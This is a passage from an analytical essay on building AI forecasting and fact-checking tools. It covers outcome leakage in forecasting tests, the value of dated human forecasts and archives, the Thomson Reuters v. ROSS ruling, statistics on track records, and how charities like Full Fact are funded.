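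Later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had probably seen the outcomes in training, scored 0.136, where lower is better. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose outcomes were too recent for either model to have seen. The models' reasoning rarely included anything from after the permitted date, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. Models trained to reason at length produced the most convincing explanations and kept more of the advantage they had from seeing the outcomes.

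A fixed collection loses value through leakage as newer models train on later data. Suppose a charity collects 12,000 questions that resolved evenly over 2025. A model whose training data end in December 2024 can practise on all of them, one whose data end in June 2025 can practise on only the 6,000 that resolved later, and one whose data end in December 2025 can practise on none. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their own dataset has this problem, so they describe the general method before the data.

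Leakage can also come through web searches, because publishers update old articles and search engines rank pages using later information. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after the forecast, and used Claude Haiku to screen the remaining results. In one example, their model had to estimate in June 2026 how likely Donald Trump was to have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected both pages the model tried to open, and the model's reasoning then discussed what Trump might do "if elected". It still gave a reasonable estimate of 20%, and no meeting took place. But a test with this kind of filtering can underrate a system that would have current news in real use.

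Live tests avoid both kinds of leakage, so the strongest evidence for Lightning Rod's method is the result of a later model, Foresight-v3, which Lightning Rod (2026) reports in fourth place on ForecastBench's questions about the future. But in a smaller live test, reported in *scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting*, a bot whose model had trained on outcomes beat simpler bots on questions with numerical answers but lost to them on yes-or-no questions and overall.

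### Data that takes time to collect

In its 2026 essay on automated development, Forethought separates data that AI can create from data that people must collect over time, such as recordings of researchers' discussions. It recommends starting on the slower kind now, because more AI labour may not speed it up. A builder can apply this to forecasting by asking what another group would need to reproduce a collection:

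| Data | Example | What another group would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data that AI can generate | Questions written from last year's news | Computing power and a few careful filters |
| Data that takes time | Forecasts that people recorded before an event | To have started earlier |
| Data that one body holds | A ministry's records of which projects finished on time | Permission |

Forecasts recorded before an event keep their value because nobody can make them afterwards. An AI system can write many questions about 2025 at any time, but it cannot find out what an expert thought in March 2025 unless somebody wrote it down. With such records, a builder can compare even the most recent system with people who did not know the outcome, and can see which arguments misled them.

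Web archives gain value in a similar way. Chandak and colleagues relied on Common Crawl's news archive, which stores monthly copies of articles as they appeared at the time. Finnveden suggested using such copies to work out when a text first existed. However, Reuters, the Associated Press and other leading news organisations have blocked this collection, so the free archive has gaps that will be hard to fill later. An institution with the publishers' permission could preserve the original versions of these articles, which neither a charity nor a better model could reconstruct.

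The other way to make old outcomes useful again is to train models only on data that predates them. Finnveden proposed training a model on texts in chronological order. This method could produce models trained on nothing from the last three years, or perhaps the last thirty. Researchers could then compare ways of forecasting several years ahead without waiting years for the results.

*Fake Date Tests* (2026), a study of economic forecasting, notes that these models are costly to train and that existing ones are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern models, which limits their quality. A forecasting method that helps a weak model may not help a strong one. Finnveden also pointed out that a developer has to commit to chronological order before an expensive training run begins. For now, older open models are a cheap substitute, since a model released in April 2025 contains no information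 about what happened that May unless someone retrains it.

### Data that its owner can withhold

A ministry can keep its project records confidential, but owners of published material have to rely on contracts and copyright. A ruling against the start-up ROSS Intelligence shows how far copyright can protect them.

ROSS wanted to build an AI search tool for lawyers and train it with headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. A headnote is a short summary, written by Westlaw's editors, of a point of law in a court decision. The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* explains that Thomson Reuters refused ROSS a licence and ROSS got round the refusal through another company, LegalEase. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. In 2025, a judge found that at least 2,243 of the headnotes ROSS had copied were original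 enough for copyright.

On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the headnotes showed "a creative spark". The court held that ROSS had not made fair use of them, because it hoped to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a very similar purpose. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether training AI on copyrighted material can be fair use.

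This is somewhat encouraging for owners of carefully written summaries or expert explanations. It helps owners of resolved questions much less, because copyright protects the expression of facts, not the facts themselves. Anyone may record that Svyrydenko became prime minister and write a new question about it.

Even the wording of a question may get little protection. Under a legal principle called merger, copyright does not cover an expression if there are only a few ways to express the idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court applied this principle wrongly to the headnotes. A question asking whether a minister will resign by 30 June can be worded in even fewer ways than a headnote.

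The ruling has other limits. It binds only the federal courts in one region, and it concerns only part of the case, so the lawsuit can continue. ROSS's tool found passages in existing court decisions and did not write text, unlike the generative models behind chatbots. In June 2025, federal judges in California had ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that Anthropic's and Meta's training of such models on books was fair use. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute an ordinary copyright case, so a frontier developer that trained a general model on the same headnotes might get a different result. Thomson Reuters also spent more than six years in court, which few charities could afford, so a charity with valuable records would do better to control access to them from the start.

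The ruling may also hurt builders of epistemic AI, who often want to train on other people's work. A charity that copied a publisher's fact-checks to build a competing fact-checker would be in much the same position as ROSS, although a court might take into account that it isn't run for profit.

### Publishing a collection or keeping it

The company Lightning Rod published both Foresight-32B and its training data. Chandak and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Afifi and colleagues also released their data. These releases suggest that none of the four groups expected to gain much by keeping ordinary resolved questions secret. Lightning Rod still advertises subject-specific models that customers can run privately on their own data.

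A charity has a stronger case for publishing its data, since a general model trained on it would bring better forecasts to far more people than the charity's own tool. The benefit may extend beyond forecasting. Chandak and colleagues found that after training on outcomes, their model was also better at judging how likely its answers were to be right on tests of general facts and science. Developers could use such training to make chatbots guess less often when they don't know an answer.

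Developers also had room to improve their models' forecasting. Mantic wrote in March 2026 that, to its knowledge, nobody had specifically trained the general models behind the best forecasting systems to forecast. But a developer that wants 50,000 ordinary news questions can already download Chandak and colleagues' collection or generate newer ones, so publishing another such set would change little. If a charity persuaded a ministry to release the outcomes of 5,000 past projects, with the estimates officials made at the start, developers would get data they could not produce themselves.

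Published questions soon stop being useful as tests, so a charity can release some of its resolved questions for training and keep the rest secret. It can hold back its experts' forecasts until each event is over, so that competing systems cannot copy them, and then release them with their dates and reasons. There is little reason to wait much longer with ordinary questions, because they become less useful for training as new models learn the outcomes. A ministry's confidential records do not lose their usefulness this way as long as they stay out of the training data, so the charity can take more time to agree with the ministry on what it may safely release.

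## Track records and networks of experts

A public forecasting track record takes time to build because the forecasts have to be made before anyone knows the outcomes. A company can download 50,000 resolved questions in an afternoon, but that does not give it a track record. The record helps people decide whether to believe the forecaster's next forecast, though it is of little use as training data. Expert networks, which are groups of vetted people whom an organisation can call on for forecasts, judgements or reviews, also take time to build, because somebody has to find out which people are good.

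### The advantage of being first

In his January 2024 list of project ideas for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argued that anyone who wants the public to trust an institution many years from now should start it immediately. Whoever fills a niche first may gain a "semi-permanent advantage" from having the longest history. His models included GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its research in enough detail for critics to spot-check it, and the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s to rely less on the executive branch for budget analysis.

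Finnveden gave another reason to hurry. In many controversies, nobody yet knows which side AI's answers will favor, so opponents might agree now that a method is reliable. Once they know the answers, the losing side has a reason to deny that the method works.

Scott Alexander's experience suggests that such agreement may be fragile. In July 2026 he praised AI forecasters at length, then asked two of them how likely a US-China treaty to slow down AI was, a cause in which his movement had invested heavily. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He dismissed these forecasts, saying such systems aren't good at this kind of question, and admitted that he was rejecting their answers the first time they really challenged his views.

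People can also settle on trusting the wrong tool early. Forethought calls this "trust lock-in" and worries about it most for tools that track misinformation, because a tool that many people trust to tell them what is true has enormous influence. Forethought still does not recommend waiting, because some tool will come first anyway, and if the people who worry about lock-in hold back, somebody less careful may build it. Its main safeguard is to let outsiders audit how the tools work and behave.

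Lock-in is less of a danger in forecasting, where newcomers can prove themselves with scores. Torchcast's entries reached the top of ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July 2026, regardless of older firms' reputations. But public scoring also makes being first less valuable. Claim checkers have no such scoreboard, so starting early gives them a bigger advantage, and a mediocre checker that starts early does more harm.

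### How long a record takes to build

Suppose a forecasting service's Brier score is truly 0.01 better than a competitor's. To show the difference, both have to answer the same questions, and the number they need is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ d)²

Here d is the true difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences on single questions, which measures how much luck affects them. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. If s is 0.15 and d is 0.01, the service needs (2.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.01)² = 42², or about 1,760 questions. That is about 18 seasons of 100 questions, which would take six years at Metaculus's three seasons a year.

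| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed | Time at 100 questions every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1,760 | 6 years |
| 0.02 | about 440 | 20 months |
| 0.04 | about 110 | 8 months |

The two systems in the earlier example, which always answered 70% and 60%, had the same difference of 0.01 but needed only about 320 questions. However, that number gives roughly an even chance of detecting the difference, and the difference between systems that research each question separately will usually vary more from question to question.

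Shorter records often mislead. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, FutureSearch's bot had one of the five best average scores but answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, partly because a bot with few forecasts may just have been lucky, so it placed FutureSearch's bot 41st.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose they come in groups of five, with each group about a single event, and the differences within each group have a correlation of 0.5. Each group then gives only as much information as 1.7 independent questions, and the service needs about 5,300 questions instead of 1,760.

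Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, collected AI forecasts on 38 possible threats to it in 2027–2028, such as defiance of court orders. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that FutureSearch's average probability was 42%, compared with 34% for Mantic and 31% for Preseen. If American politics turns out calmer than expected, Preseen could beat FutureSearch on many of these questions for that reason alone.

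Using software to write and resolve questions shortens the wait for a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an entry a preliminary rank once 225 of its automatic questions have resolved, usually about ten days after the forecasts arrive. If those questions were independent, they could detect a difference in scores of about 0.03. But share prices often move together, so the smallest detectable difference is probably larger. A good record on share prices and conflict statistics is also weak evidence of how well a system would forecast the effects of a new law.

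People's reputations can also fail to carry over from one subject to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some forecasters became respected for predicting AI's technical progress, while politics and the economy increasingly determine what happens with AI. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early set of predictions, the technical forecasts mostly held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly did not. A service should therefore report its scores by subject. But if it covers four subjects equally, it needs four times as many questions in total to show the same advantage in each as it would need for one subject.

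### Whose record it is

A service that changed its model every four months would use 18 models in the six years needed to show an advantage of 0.01. Each model would answer about 100 questions, enough to detect only a large difference, so it is unclear what the six-year record would be evidence about.

Metaculus's leaderboard of general models assigns each record to a model, which makes clear what Metaculus is measuring. But a new model appears only after it accumulates enough forecasts for comparison, and it may be out of date by the time its record is long enough to be useful. Testing models on old questions is not a safe way to build a record faster, because the answers can leak to the models, and Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* calls for live tournaments instead.

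The track record could instead be for the method, the scaffolding that stays in place when the model changes. Cassi kept the overall design of its ForecastBench system between January and July 2026 while improving how it gathers and organises information. If a service beats Metaculus's baseline bot every season, with both using the same model in each season, evidence for its method builds up even as the models change. That evidence covers only the method's lead over the baseline, which may shrink as models improve.

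People may also trust the institution that chooses the model and takes responsibility for the result. FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* uses a new model that its forecaster built from scratch and called an "intellectual successor and not direct successor". Readers who trusted it because of earlier forecasts were trusting the forecaster's judgement more than any particular code.

An institution's record is good evidence only if it includes the failures. A company that enters several bots can advertise whichever does best. If the bots are equally skilled, their luck is unrelated, and each one's average score is as uncertain as a leading bot's was in spring 2026, the best of two will finish on average about 1.2 points above its true level, and the best of five about 2.5 points above. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) guards against selective reporting by dating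 each forecast and continuing to show resolved and annulled questions.

For a project meant to outlast many models, the institution's record is the most useful of these, because the others end or weaken with each model change. But a history of honest reporting does not show that the current model is accurate. A service can check this by running the old and new versions together on 200 automatic questions before it switches. If the questions are independent, this should reveal a drop of 0.03 within weeks, and the service can publish the result under both versions' names.

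Alexander thinks an AI forecaster could eventually earn a reputation like that of the election forecaster Nate Silver, and that everyone could then use it, whereas Silver's time is limited. If the company running the forecaster quietly switched to a cheaper, worse model, customers might keep trusting it for years unless someone outside the company kept scoring its forecasts.

### What experts add when bots forecast as well

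By summer 2026, the best forecasting bots and Metaculus's professional forecasters scored too closely to tell which were better, so another expert's forecast on an ordinary question adds little. Organisations still use experts to benchmark AI, write and resolve forecasting questions, and judge work that can't be checked against an outcome.

Benchmarks of human forecasting go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done against today's systems, and it acknowledges that this extrapolation "grows less reliable over time". The new round it planned for fall 2026 would help, but "human level" may no longer mean the same thing. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Unless the Institute forbids this, the new round will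 measure people working with AI. Either way, the panel will need replacing in a few years, so the ability to assemble a good panel again is more durable than any one panel.

The specialists at Bright Line Watch turned broad worries about democratic decline into 39 precise questions for their Democracy Threat Index, which launched on Metaculus in December 2025. One asks whether a senior military leader on active duty will join an election campaign or take a civilian executive position. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 7% for 2025–2026, while two AI systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, put it at 100% and 99%. Both systems had found that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress within six months of leaving active duty, which already met the question's criteria. Metaculus resolved the question as yes.

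The AI systems' research also led Metaculus to resolve a question about a government contract and to annul one about company mergers because the question's criteria were faulty. But on four other questions, one or both systems gave high probabilities based on past events that Bright Line Watch did not think sufficient. For example, Preseen put the chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics at 98%, while Metaculus forecasters put it at 3%. Experts still had to decide which events counted, but AI can make them more productive by finding the cases they need to rule on.

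In July 2026, Bright Line Watch also asked 568 political scientists to forecast six of the events and published their answers beside those of the AI systems. Its experts had been too pessimistic in past surveys, so it used their record to adjust the new forecasts. A track record can thus make forecasts more useful even when it doesn't prove that one forecaster is better than another.

The adjusted expert forecast was a 14% chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede. Metaculus forecasters said 17%, and the AI systems' forecasts ranged from 26% to 42%. Six questions are too few to show which group forecasts better. The dates also differ, since Mantic made its forecasts in June and the Metaculus figures are from August.

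### Experts as judges

Some questions, such as whether a policy paper's argument is sound, are never settled by events, so people who want to test AI reviewers on them have to compare them with human reviewers. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of economics and policy research, pays two experts $350 to $450 each per paper. Management and other costs bring the total to about $1,700 per paper. The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal*, addressed to Coefficient Giving, offers more than 100 of these expert reviews as a benchmark for AI.

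In a pilot with 55 papers, GPT-5.2 Pro's ratings correlated with the human ratings at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, depending on what they were rating. That is hard to interpret without knowing how closely the human reviewers agreed with each other. If the reviewers' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.5, the model may have done about as well as another reviewer. The Unjournal acknowledges that expert reviews are "not a 'ground truth'". It plans to rely partly on criticisms that several reviewers made, particularly those that the paper's authors accepted.

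The pilot also shows why people may have to check a model's comparison of AI and human reviews. Human reviewers found a unit conversion error in one paper. The AI reviewer missed it and instead criticised the wording of a question about ingredient costs, a fault already acknowledged in the paper. Another model compared the two criticisms and rated them a 90% match. A test that relied on that rating would have wrongly credited the AI reviewer with finding the conversion error.

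First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) used experts to supply problems and judge answers. Mathematicians submitted research problems they had solved but not published, and First Proof selected ten. In October, about 30 referees graded the solutions from five AI systems without knowing which system had written each one. They gave separate scores for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. A general model may soon be able to grade all three, but somebody would have to compare its grades with the referees' before relying on it.

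Better AI could make independent judges harder to find. The Unjournal notes that people already use AI for peer review, often without permission. If a paid reviewer secretly copies a model's opinion, the organisation spends $400 on an opinion it could have got from the model for a few dollars, and the benchmark makes the model look closer to human experts than it is. A network that knows its members and checks their work has an advantage over one that recruits strangers for each job.

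If AI reviews prove reliable enough to replace some of the human work, The Unjournal expects its cost to fall to about $400 per paper. The evidence for that reliability would come partly from its human reviewers. The Unjournal would still need new human reviews from time to time, because results for one model may not hold for the next.

### Demand for human forecasters in 2026

The clearest sign of falling demand is the end of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which gathered forecasts from several thousand analysts, specialists and members of the public. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, launched it that September to inform US government policy. The following May, RAND (2025) still hoped to make it the world's leading enterprise of its kind. By August 2026 it had closed, leaving only a read-only archive. Its history, which went back to earlier programmes at two universities,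 did not give it a lasting advantage. AI competition may have contributed to the closure, but a loss of funding or a change in RAND's priorities could also explain it.

AI forecasts can be much cheaper than human ones, which gives buyers a reason to switch. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. By Alexander's estimate, a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Nobody will know for years whether any of these forecasts was good, but the $8 forecast was close to the superforecaster's and cost less than a thousandth of the estimated price of a team.

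Other evidence points to continuing demand for human forecasters. In mid-2026, Metaculus was still advertising professional forecasters for hire, and Alexander reports that large hedge funds such as Bridgewater keep trying to recruit superforecasters. AI forecasting also creates some work for people. Metaculus used its professionals as a benchmark again that summer, and de Neufville, a human forecaster, has been working with Preseen. De Neufville thinks the open question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

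None of these sources counts how many forecasts people bought in 2025 or 2026, so we can't tell whether total demand rose or fell. The pattern is consistent with buyers using AI for routine forecasts and paying people to test it, supervise it or work where a small advantage is worth a lot of money. A charity that builds a network mainly to sell routine forecasts is therefore taking a large risk.

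A network of experts for testing and judging AI has better prospects, but a hedge fund or a frontier developer can hire the same people and pay them more. The charity can still keep its record of how each member performed. Unless the charity had published the scores, a competitor would need hundreds of questions to tell the best experts from the average ones.

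## Public-interest work that earns little money

The argument for choosing projects that earn little is that companies pursue revenue, so work that the public needs but nobody pays for tends not to get done. A hedge fund, for example, can outbid a charity for a good forecaster because better forecasts make the fund money. A warning that a region will run short of nurses could help thousands of patients, but none of them would pay the forecaster for it.

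80,000 Hours applies this argument to forecasting. It expects companies to build AI forecasters for financial trading by default, but sees much less commercial pressure to predict other things or to make good tools for reasoning about ethics. It considers AI for health care and education useful, but is less excited about it because the market rewards it more.

### Forecasting for traders and for everyone else

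The first part of this prediction soon came true. In mid-2026, the founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder reported that their system was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both founders' figures, though he notes that the second could be luck.

The second part has held up less well. FutureSearch was the company beating the stock market, and its system also gave Alexander the $8 forecast on whether colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system cited 212 sources and considered vaccine trials, air-cleaning equipment and the project's budget, much as it might have researched a drug company's shares. Alexander's best guess is that bots are very slightly better than top human forecasters in finance and very slightly worse at everything else. If so, most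 of the skill carries over from finance to other subjects.

Public-interest users can also avoid the cost of development. Suppose a forecasting system costs $5 million to build and $8 per question to run. A health charity with 500 questions would spend about $10,000 per question if it built the system itself. If traders have already paid for the development and the company that runs the system charges the charity only the running cost, the charity pays $8 per question, or $4,000 in total.

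This works only if the company sells access. When Alexander wrote, FutureSearch's system was the only one he knew of that was open to the public, and it came with $20 of free credit. Preseen's was in a closed trial with a waiting list. A company that trades on its forecasts has a reason to keep them secret, because other traders who acted on them would remove the profit. That reason does not apply to a forecast about colds, but the company might still earn more by using its computing power for trading. However, the founder who made $2 million said the AI had already made the easiest profits on Kalshi, and that similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. Selling answers may look more attractive as trading profits shrink.

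Traders' money does not pay for everything a public forecasting service needs. A trading firm looks for questions that the market has mispriced, and it has little reason to publish its answers with their dates. The specialists at Bright Line Watch instead chose questions about threats to American democracy, and they publish their dated answers.

Somebody also has to record the outcomes. Exchanges record share prices, but FutureSearch warned in its answer that the United States does not routinely count colds across its population. If the project to end colds succeeds, that may be hard to prove, and then nobody will learn whether 7% was a good forecast. A charity could pay for a regular survey of colds, which no forecasting company is likely to do.

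Most of the cost of keeping a service going is labour. Rerunning 200 questions every month at $8 each would cost $19,200 a year. One employee to revise the questions, correct mistakes and explain the results to officials might cost $100,000.

Officials may still ignore the results. Alexander points out that governments adopt many policies that no expert really supports, and he doubts that adding an AI to the experts would change much. He also sees clever people post false claims online every day that a quick check with a chatbot would have corrected. Even when forecasts are easy to produce, a charity therefore still has to do the parts of the job that depend most on people.

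### Services that developers gave away

Developers have done a good deal of unprofitable work, contrary to the rule's assumption. The table lists free services and grants from Google (including its incubator Jigsaw), Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Service or grant | Started | Reason given at the time or since | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Representatives API | 2014 | Little such data was available | Closed in April 2025 |
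| Fact-check labels in Google Search | 2017 | To show readers what had been checked | Removed from June 2025 |
| Jigsaw's Perspective API | 2017 | To help online conversations flourish | Closes on 31 December 2026 |
| Google's funding of Full Fact's AI tools | 2019 | To fight misinformation | Ended by October 2025 |
| Anthropic's election banners in Claude | 2024 | To point voters to reliable sources | In use for the US midterms |
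| Jigsaw's tools for public deliberation | By 2025 | To give people more say in decisions | Continuing |
| OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund | 2025 | To help nonprofits use AI | Renewed for 2026 |
| Voting data and live results in ChatGPT | 2026 | To help people find reliable information | In use for the US midterms |

Perspective scores a comment from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion. A program that sends it a comment gets the score back in about a tenth of a second. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included The New York Times. They found 241 papers that used or studied it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

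Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and that there is now less demand for a separate tool like Perspective. Jigsaw is not helping users move to another service. By this account, advances in AI made Perspective redundant, as they would many of the projects that charities might build.

A newspaper that wants to catch abusive comments today can probably replace Jigsaw's Perspective with a general model. Researchers who compare comments from 2019 with comments from 2026 also need a measure that stays the same, and Perspective never reliably provided one because Jigsaw retrained it without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A company's general model could cause the same problem if the company changes or withdraws it.

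Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools. They think the main obstacle is how little their field values such work, rather than a lack of technical ability. To keep some of the old measurements available, they released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. A maintained, documented successor to Perspective would fit the low-revenue rule well, since many researchers need one and few could pay much for it.

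Google's fact-check labels relied on ClaimReview, a short piece of code that fact-checkers add to their articles so that search engines can show the claim and the verdict next to the link. Google said in 2019 that fact checks appeared more than 11 million times a day in its search results and news service. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) reports that people in the European Union saw them more than 120 million times in six months of 2024.

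Google (2025) dropped its fact-check labels along with those for vehicle listings and estimated salaries, saying they were not commonly used in Search and no longer gave users much extra value. A spokesperson said tests had shown no effect on traffic to the fact-checkers' pages, according to Poynter (2025), a journalism nonprofit. Traffic does not count readers who saw the verdict in the search results and had no need to click. Fact-checkers got no warning, but their work can still be used. They had tagged more than 250,000 articles, any search engine can use the open code, and some fact-checkers now use it to supply chatbots.

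The Representatives API was a simpler service that took an American address from a website and returned the names of the people elected to represent it. Google's *Notice of Turndown of the Representatives API* (2024) gave users a year's warning and said that other providers now offered the data. Other providers did offer it, but one user who asked about prices found that they were about ten times what the user's project earned. The nonprofit that had supplied Google's data decided not to run a replacement service, but it offered files to suitable organisations at prices based on what they could afford.

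Users soon found free data on members of Congress and state legislatures. Data on local officials was harder to find because their names are scattered over thousands of government websites. In October 2025, Vaghamshi (2025) was still asking for a free source in *Regarding Local ELected Official Data*. The following January, someone replied that a few users had begun building one together. Google was still telling people in April 2026 that the service was gone, as in its reply to Rausch (2026) in *Get Existing Elected Officials*.

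These three services each lasted about eight to eleven years, longer than many charities can plan for. The sample is biased, because closures of popular services attract attention and small experiments that ended after a year are easy to miss. Still, a builder who assumes that developers never do unprofitable work could spend years competing with a free Google product. A free product may also discourage others from building alternatives. Perspective became the standard partly because other researchers already used it, so its closure leaves them with fewer alternatives than they might have had if it had charged from the start.

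Jigsaw has meanwhile turned to public deliberation. Its sensemaking software summarises large numbers of residents' statements and votes by topic within minutes, and shows where people agree. Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it in a consultation about the city's future. The Ash Center's *The Ecosystem of Deliberative Technologies for Public Input* notes that the city collected views with Polis, a separate tool, and analysed them with Jigsaw's software. Jigsaw then began using AI to support a nationwide conversation for the 250th anniversary of the founding of the United States.

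Jigsaw's *Building for Agency in the AI Era* calls its work a starting point and "a proof-of-concept". Jigsaw has published the code, so a city could keep using the software if Jigsaw lost interest, which is not possible with Perspective's model. The city would still need someone to maintain the software, invite residents who rarely take part, and persuade the council to respond. A charity could do this work without writing a competing program.

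### Voting information and grants in 2026

Before the 2026 midterms, three developers gave voters free information from the same nonprofit, Democracy Works. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner in Claude that sends people who ask about registration or polling places to TurboVote, the nonprofit's website. ChatGPT showed Democracy Works data in its answers, and OpenAI added live vote counts from the Associated Press for the United States and Brazil. Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) announced similar features for Google Search and Gemini.

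The companies presented this as help for voters, but it also improves their products. A chatbot that sends people to the wrong polling station embarrasses its developer, as the outside tests did that autumn. Developers therefore have some commercial reason to display voting data, especially just before an election. The companies did not say in any of the three announcements how long the arrangement will last.

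Democracy Works does the slower work of compiling the rules with officials and watching for changes. It supplies all three developers and reaches their users, whereas a charity that made its own voting chatbot would have competed with them. It also faces less risk than a charity that depends on one developer, since voters could still get its data from the others if one dropped it. The announcements do not mention any payment to Democracy Works, so they do not show whether this position pays for the work.

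Developers also give money to other organisations. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit side, gave 208 American community groups $40.5 million in December 2025, an average of about $195,000 each, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The foundation later added $9.5 million and committed another $50 million for 2026. Community journalism is one of three areas for the new money, and applicants do not have to use OpenAI's products.

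The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) limits most grants to American charities with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million. It excludes university research centres and think tanks that belong to larger institutions. A four-person team with a new claim checker could not have applied. The fund mainly helps established groups learn to use AI, so most of the money for building new epistemic tools has to come from other donors.

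OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects led by independent organisations, which may test and challenge the policy proposals that OpenAI published in April. But OpenAI chose the subject, so a group that wanted to study something else would need a different funder.

### Who pays a fact-checking charity

A charity that takes on unprofitable work faces the same problem that kept companies away, because the people it helps do not pay the charity either. Full Fact, a British charity, checks claims by politicians and the media and builds AI tools for other fact-checkers. The tools pick out claims worth checking and find repeats of claims that fact-checkers have already examined. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) reports that 29 organisations in 14 countries used the tools in 2025.

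Those users pay for only a small part of the work. In 2023, Full Fact earned £10,822 from selling its AI tools, while a Google charitable fund gave £522,632 towards them. The table, based on Full Fact's *Funding*, shows the main sources of money in the following two years.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | £849,000 | £360,000 |
| Meta | £353,000 | £407,000 |
| Charitable trusts and foundations | £911,000 | £955,000 |
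| Individual donors | £403,000 | £427,000 |
| Sales of AI tools and training | £125,000 | £60,000 |
| Total income, including other sources | £2.9 million | £3.05 million |

The table includes only payments that Full Fact lists individually, so the totals for Google and for sales may be too low. Full Fact estimates that Google contributed more than £1 million in 2024, over a third of Full Fact's income, including money from other funds that Google supports. Google and Meta together provided nearly half of Full Fact's income.

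Google began supporting Full Fact's AI tools in 2019 with a $2 million grant, which *Full Fact secures $2 million Google AI grant to fight misinformation* describes as part of the company's AI Impact Challenge. Seven Google developers also worked with the charity for six months. In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had cut or failed to renew all its funding for the charity.

Full Fact's income was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2024, because some of Google's money had already arrived and other grants had grown. The loss affected staffing first. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* that Full Fact cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce, at the end of 2025. It kept its fact-checking, technology and policy work going, but was probably publishing fewer fact checks than a year earlier. It owns the tools Google helped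 it build, so it can keep developing them.

When Full Fact announced the loss of Google's funding in October, it appealed to the public for monthly donations. It had more than 2,000 monthly donors by then, and their number and gifts have since grown. Small donations can keep a charity going through a bad year, but to replace Google's £1 million a year, 2,000 donors would each have to give about £42 more every month.

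The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American funder, gave a larger sum, £400,000, for the first year of a new benchmark. Full Fact will use it to measure how accurate and reliable models such as ChatGPT are, and whether their sourcing is transparent. The grant is about 40% of what Google had provided, but it pays for a new project, so it does not restore the lost fact checks. It does move Full Fact towards work that AI developers cannot credibly do themselves. Losing Google's money also removes one conflict of interest if Full Fact rates Google's models. Full Fact still takes money from Meta, another developer, and hopes that Google will fund it again.

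Full Fact survived because it still had about two thirds of its income. Other fact-checkers fared worse when Meta ended its programme in the United States in January 2025. The International Fact-Checking Network later wrote that several outlets had shrunk and nearly a third of the organisations it accredits had closed. Before hiring many people, a builder who chooses work with little revenue therefore needs several funders and a plan for losing the largest one.

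The rule still holds, but the objection means that a builder has to look for work that users will not pay for but someone else will fund. If the funder is a developer, the project gives up some of its independence.

### Unprofitable, unpopular and overlooked work

Low revenue alone does not explain why Google stopped funding fact-checking. Fact-checking probably earned the company nothing in 2019 either, and Google paid for it anyway. Full Fact believes that Google and other American technology companies changed course to please the Trump administration. The charity had just lost its funding when it gave this explanation, but other events are consistent with it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that Google also stopped funding AAP FactCheck in Australia, so the decision was not only about one charity's performance. Meta ended its programme in the United States but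 kept it elsewhere, although it presumably earns no more from fact checks in Britain.

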